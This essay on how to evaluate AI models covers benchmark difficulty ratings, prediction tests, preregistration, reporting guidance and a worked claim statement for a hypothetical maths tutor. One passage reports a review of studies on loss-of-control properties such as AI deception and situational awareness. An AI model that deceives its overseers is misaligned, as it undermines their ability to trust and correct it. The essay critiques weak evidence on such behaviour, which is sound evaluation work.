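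The ratings help to explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Microsoft reports that tests with "reasoning" in their description differ greatly in what they demand, and that the same model can score above 90% on an easy one and below 15% on a hard one. Some also require specialised knowledge. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides are partly right. This seems fair, and it is better to ask how much reasoning a model can handle than whether it can reason. But this still assumes that the rating for reasoning measures the demand for reasoning, and ratings based on what people find hard may not match what is hard for a model.

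### What prediction adds

An explanation that fits old results may have fitted chance patterns in them, so predicting new results is a stricter test. But this test is informative only if the prediction beats a simpler one.

Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted how the best fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. A model's other scores were clearly more useful for prediction than its size. But the advantage over principal components wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The predictions therefore don't show that Kearns's factors are closer than principal components to the models' real abilities.

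Ai2 used *BenchMIRT* to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. The predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% under the assumption that a model does as well on each question as on its benchmark overall. This is good evidence that the differences between questions are real. But the plain average was slightly better than *BenchMIRT* at ranking models on hidden questions. *BenchMIRT* also needs other models' answers to a question before it can make a prediction, so it couldn't help with a question a pupil has just typed in.

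ADeLe can predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, because someone can rate the question before any model has answered it. Microsoft reports that these predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and beat traditional methods. How good 88% is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model solves 80% of the questions, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time.

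*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that about ten well-chosen items can predict a model's score on several safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. But this doesn't show that the benchmarks measure safety, because the items would predict the full score equally well if a benchmark measured reading instead.

To help judge whether to describe a model in terms of one ability or several, an evaluator can compare predictions based on a single difficulty rating with predictions based on several separate ratings. Suppose a teacher collects 200 new questions from pupils, and the model answers 140 correctly. Predicting that the model will always succeed is right for 140 questions. Predictions from a single rating of each question's difficulty are right for 156, and predictions from 18 separate ratings are right for 158. Rating the questions therefore helps the school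 predict which ones the model will get wrong. But predictions from the 18 ratings are right for only two more questions than predictions from the single rating, which could easily be chance, so the evaluator has little reason to describe the model in terms of 18 separate abilities.

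## Writing the claim when some assumptions fail

The hypothetical model passed some of the tests and failed others, so the evaluator has to write a claim that fits both the passes and the failures.

### Six possible responses

If the test is at fault, the evaluator should repair it before drawing conclusions. The ten new items with impossible answers, and the marking that rejected a correct number given instead of a letter, would be faults whichever model took the test. The evaluator should check the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, because checking only those marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it.

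Narrowing the claim is reasonable when the people who will use it don't need the part that failed. If the model did badly in French, a claim limited to English questions would be just as useful to a school that teaches in English. But a claim limited to correctly spelled questions, made because the model did badly on misspelled ones, would be much less useful to that school, since students make spelling mistakes.

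When users will work under different conditions, the evaluator can report a score for each condition. On the problems with new numbers, for example, the program scored 57% without a calculator and 66% with one. If the school plans to use both versions, an average is more useful, but the evaluator has to state the proportions used. If the program has a calculator in three-quarters of lessons, the expected score is 0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 57, or about 64%. Another school can substitute its own proportions.

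The evaluator can also count robustness as part of the construct. A tutor for children should be able to handle the way children write, so failing when a question is reworded is a shortcoming. Under this definition, the model's score on the two wordings is 60%, not 70%, and the evaluator has to apply the same standard to any model compared with it.

Sometimes the evaluator has to withdraw the comparison. The model beat the average pupil on one mixture of short and long questions but would lose on another. Unless the school can say why one mixture is the right one, the evaluator should drop the claim that the model is better at mathematics than the pupils.

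### When a new definition becomes an excuse

Reynolds warned that narrowing can rescue almost any failed claim, and most of the other responses can be misused in the same way. Suppose the school decided beforehand to accept the tutoring program if no more than 10% of its explanations contained errors. In the realistic test, 30 of 200 (15%) did, but 18 of those errors came from the 60 questions with spelling mistakes. The seller leaves out these questions, which lowers the error rate to 12 of 140, or 8.6%, and claims that the program passes as a tutor for correctly spelled questions. The calculation is correct, but the school didn't want a tutor only for correctly spelled questions.

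Even a subgroup that the school cares about may have a low error rate by luck. Suppose the true error rate is 15% for every kind of question, and the evaluator divides the 200 questions into four groups of 50. The chance that at least one group has an observed error rate of 10% or less is about 63%. An evaluator who finds a promising subgroup should test the model on new questions of that kind before making a claim about it.

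It helps to write as much as possible before the results arrive. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance on automated testing. *Best Practice* describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. A draft with blanks for the numbers makes it obvious if the definition changes later.

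Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, go further and fix in advance a list of the conclusions an evaluator may and may not draw. They tried this on a method for detecting faults in a simulated system. The method raised no false detections in 20 components, which gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

They had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20%, so under their list they could report "safety confirmed" but could not claim a 5% false-alarm rate. "Safety confirmed" is still an unfortunate label for a bound of 13.9% in a simulator, because readers are likely to remember only the label.

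In the same study, Zhu and Chang reinterpreted an apparent false-alarm rate of 64% after seeing the results. A separate detector had raised alarms on 29 of 45 fault-free samples, but all 29 came from two settings where the data no longer resembled the detector's reference sample, a change the detector was meant to flag. It raised no alarms on the 15 samples from the setting that matched the reference. The explanation is convincing, but Zhu and Chang hadn't planned a test of it, so they present it as a description, not a confirmed finding.

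### Matching the summary to the claim

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same problems in four set-ups. Model A scores 90%, 75%, 70% and 45%, while model B scores 72%, 71%, 69% and 68%.

| Claim | Summary to use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do this in some set-up | The best condition | 90% | 72% |
| It usually does this | The mean | 70% | 70% |
| It reliably does this | A low quantile (here, the lowest score) | 45% | 68% |

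Model A looks better, equal or much worse, depending on the claim. These means weight every set-up equally, and the evaluator has to declare that weighting.

The Network recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. For a dangerous capability, though, the worst case is the model's highest score. A school worried about bad explanations should look at A's 45%, while a developer worried about cyberattacks should look at the 90%.

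The highest of several scores is partly luck, so it needs to be checked on items that weren't used to select it. The Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another. It suggests holding back 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, but only as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items in each set matters more. With 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final test. At a score of 90%, the margin of error would be about eight points with 50 items and four points with all 200.

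Estimating a low quantile requires testing many set-ups. If the evaluator draws four at random, the chance that none comes from the worst tenth is 66% (0.9⁴). The evaluator would need 29 to have a 95% chance of including at least one from that tenth. With only four, the evaluator should write "the lowest of four tested set-ups" and leave out the word "reliably".

As with the two wordings, only the item-level results can show whether a model solves the same problems in every set-up.

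The strength of a claim should also reflect how well the test measured the right thing. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used Salaudeen and colleagues' validity framework to rate 19 studies of properties such as deception. If a study was insufficient on construct, content or external validity, they called its finding "speculative", whatever the result. Findings from studies with mostly cautionary ratings could be called "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". No study supported a stronger verdict that a property was present.

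Letting the weakest part of the evidence limit the verdict is sensible, because a realistic test of the wrong ability is no use. But the verdicts depend on where raters draw the line between "cautionary" and "insufficient". For example, the claim that models are aware of their own situation was judged "weakly implausible", but the verdict became "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. Evaluators who use such labels should publish the ratings behind them.

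### What current guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It doesn't seem to have been finalised, and the Network's July guidance still links to the draft. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) refers to a practice in the draft called "Report Qualified Claims".

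*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is a format for documenting evaluations rather than instructions for running them. It has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made an evaluation, what it covers, how it works and how reliable it is.

| | NIST draft | The Network | Bordes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Outside evaluators running existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities; agents need further guidance | Any evaluation, but the form describes the test and not one model's result |
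| Varied conditions | Concentrates on capability, but notes that many practices also suit tests of robustness | Several trials per item, and a record of every change to prompts and settings | Asks what robustness checks the test has had, such as paraphrases and repeated runs |
| Limits of inference | Qualified claims | A definition written in advance limits the claims; interpreting results is out of scope | Known limitations, including unsuitable uses |

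The most useful part of the factsheets is the list of unsuitable uses. The sample sheet for the coding test HumanEval warns against using it to judge production code, because it doesn't test style, documentation or security. The robustness entry is easier to fill in without giving much information. In the sample sheet for ImageNet, that entry lists careful labelling and several rounds of validation, which are good practices but don't show whether a model's score would stay the same under different conditions.

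None of the three would give the school everything it needs. The Network gives the most detail on running a test, but it doesn't explain how to draw a conclusion from the result. A factsheet can include a warning that scores vary with the prompt, but someone still has to measure how much they vary for the particular model.

Existing reports often omit even the basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Some of these details may be in the original reports but missing from the databases the study used. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than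 the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

Reuel and colleagues recommend tracing each score to an exact benchmark, subset and metric. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

Claims about people using a model need different guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on this subject, published in November 2026 and open for comments until February 22. "Uplift" means how much a system improves what a person can do.

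### A claim limited to cyber tasks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI tested no other capabilities, and the report states that readers can't draw inferences about them.

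It also gives the conditions. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also attempted longer attacks on simulated networks with no active defenders. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and because a model that got stuck might have lacked either cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. For the short tasks, AISI checked that a much larger token limit and the full set of 96 tasks gave the same matches between open and closed models.

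The summary is still slightly broader than the results support. The open model GLM-5.2 fits the range of four to seven months on both kinds of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was also behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on that test was therefore more than seven months.

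News coverage widened the claim further. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions cyber capabilities in its first sentence but not in its headline, so people who saw only the headline would have read a broader claim than the one AISI tested.

### A claim statement for the invented model

The evaluator could summarise the work on the 200 questions like this.

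| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Model M, version 2.1, in one named harness, with one attempt per question |
| Items | 200 school word problems in English, each with four answer options |
| Conditions varied | Ten styles of wording; new numbers and options, after removing ten faulty items; with and without a calculator |
| Conditions not varied | Language, the rest of the harness, and the presence of answer options |
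| Results and uncertainty | Original numbers, no calculator: 70%, give or take 6 points, for similar items and wordings. New numbers, in one wording: 57% without a calculator and 66% with one, each give or take 7 points for similar items |
| Supported claims | In this harness, M answers about 70% of problems like the originals correctly, in wordings like those tested. It does worse on problems like the new ones, especially without a calculator |
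| Unsupported claims | M would score 70% without answer options or in another harness. M solves the same problems however someone words them. M is better at mathematics than the pupils. M can reason mathematically |
| Unresolved | Whether M had memorised some of the original items |

The last row is there because the gap that remained with a calculator could be chance, but the evaluator hasn't ruled out memorisation.

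This statement is about the model, but the school wants to buy a tutoring program. The program needs its own statement: in a set-up like ordinary lessons, 15% of its explanations contain errors, give or take five points. That is above the school's limit of 10%, so on this evidence the school should not buy it.

### Signs that a claim has outrun its test

A reader can often spot signs of the problem without rerunning anything. Each sign is a reason to look for further evidence, not proof that the claim is false.

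- The claim names an ability, such as reasoning, while the method section describes only one kind of question.
- A limit that appears in the report is missing from its title, summary or press coverage.
- The report doesn't name the harness, or it compares scores from different harnesses as if they were the same.
- The margin of error covers only the choice of questions, but the claim extends to other wordings, tools or users.
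- The word "reliably" rests on an average, or on the best of several attempts.
- The report says that a model "cannot" do something after testing it in one set-up.
- The number of items or runs changes between the method and the results, and nobody explains what happened to the rest.
- The definition of the ability differs from the one in the plan or in the previous report, and the new definition makes the result look better.
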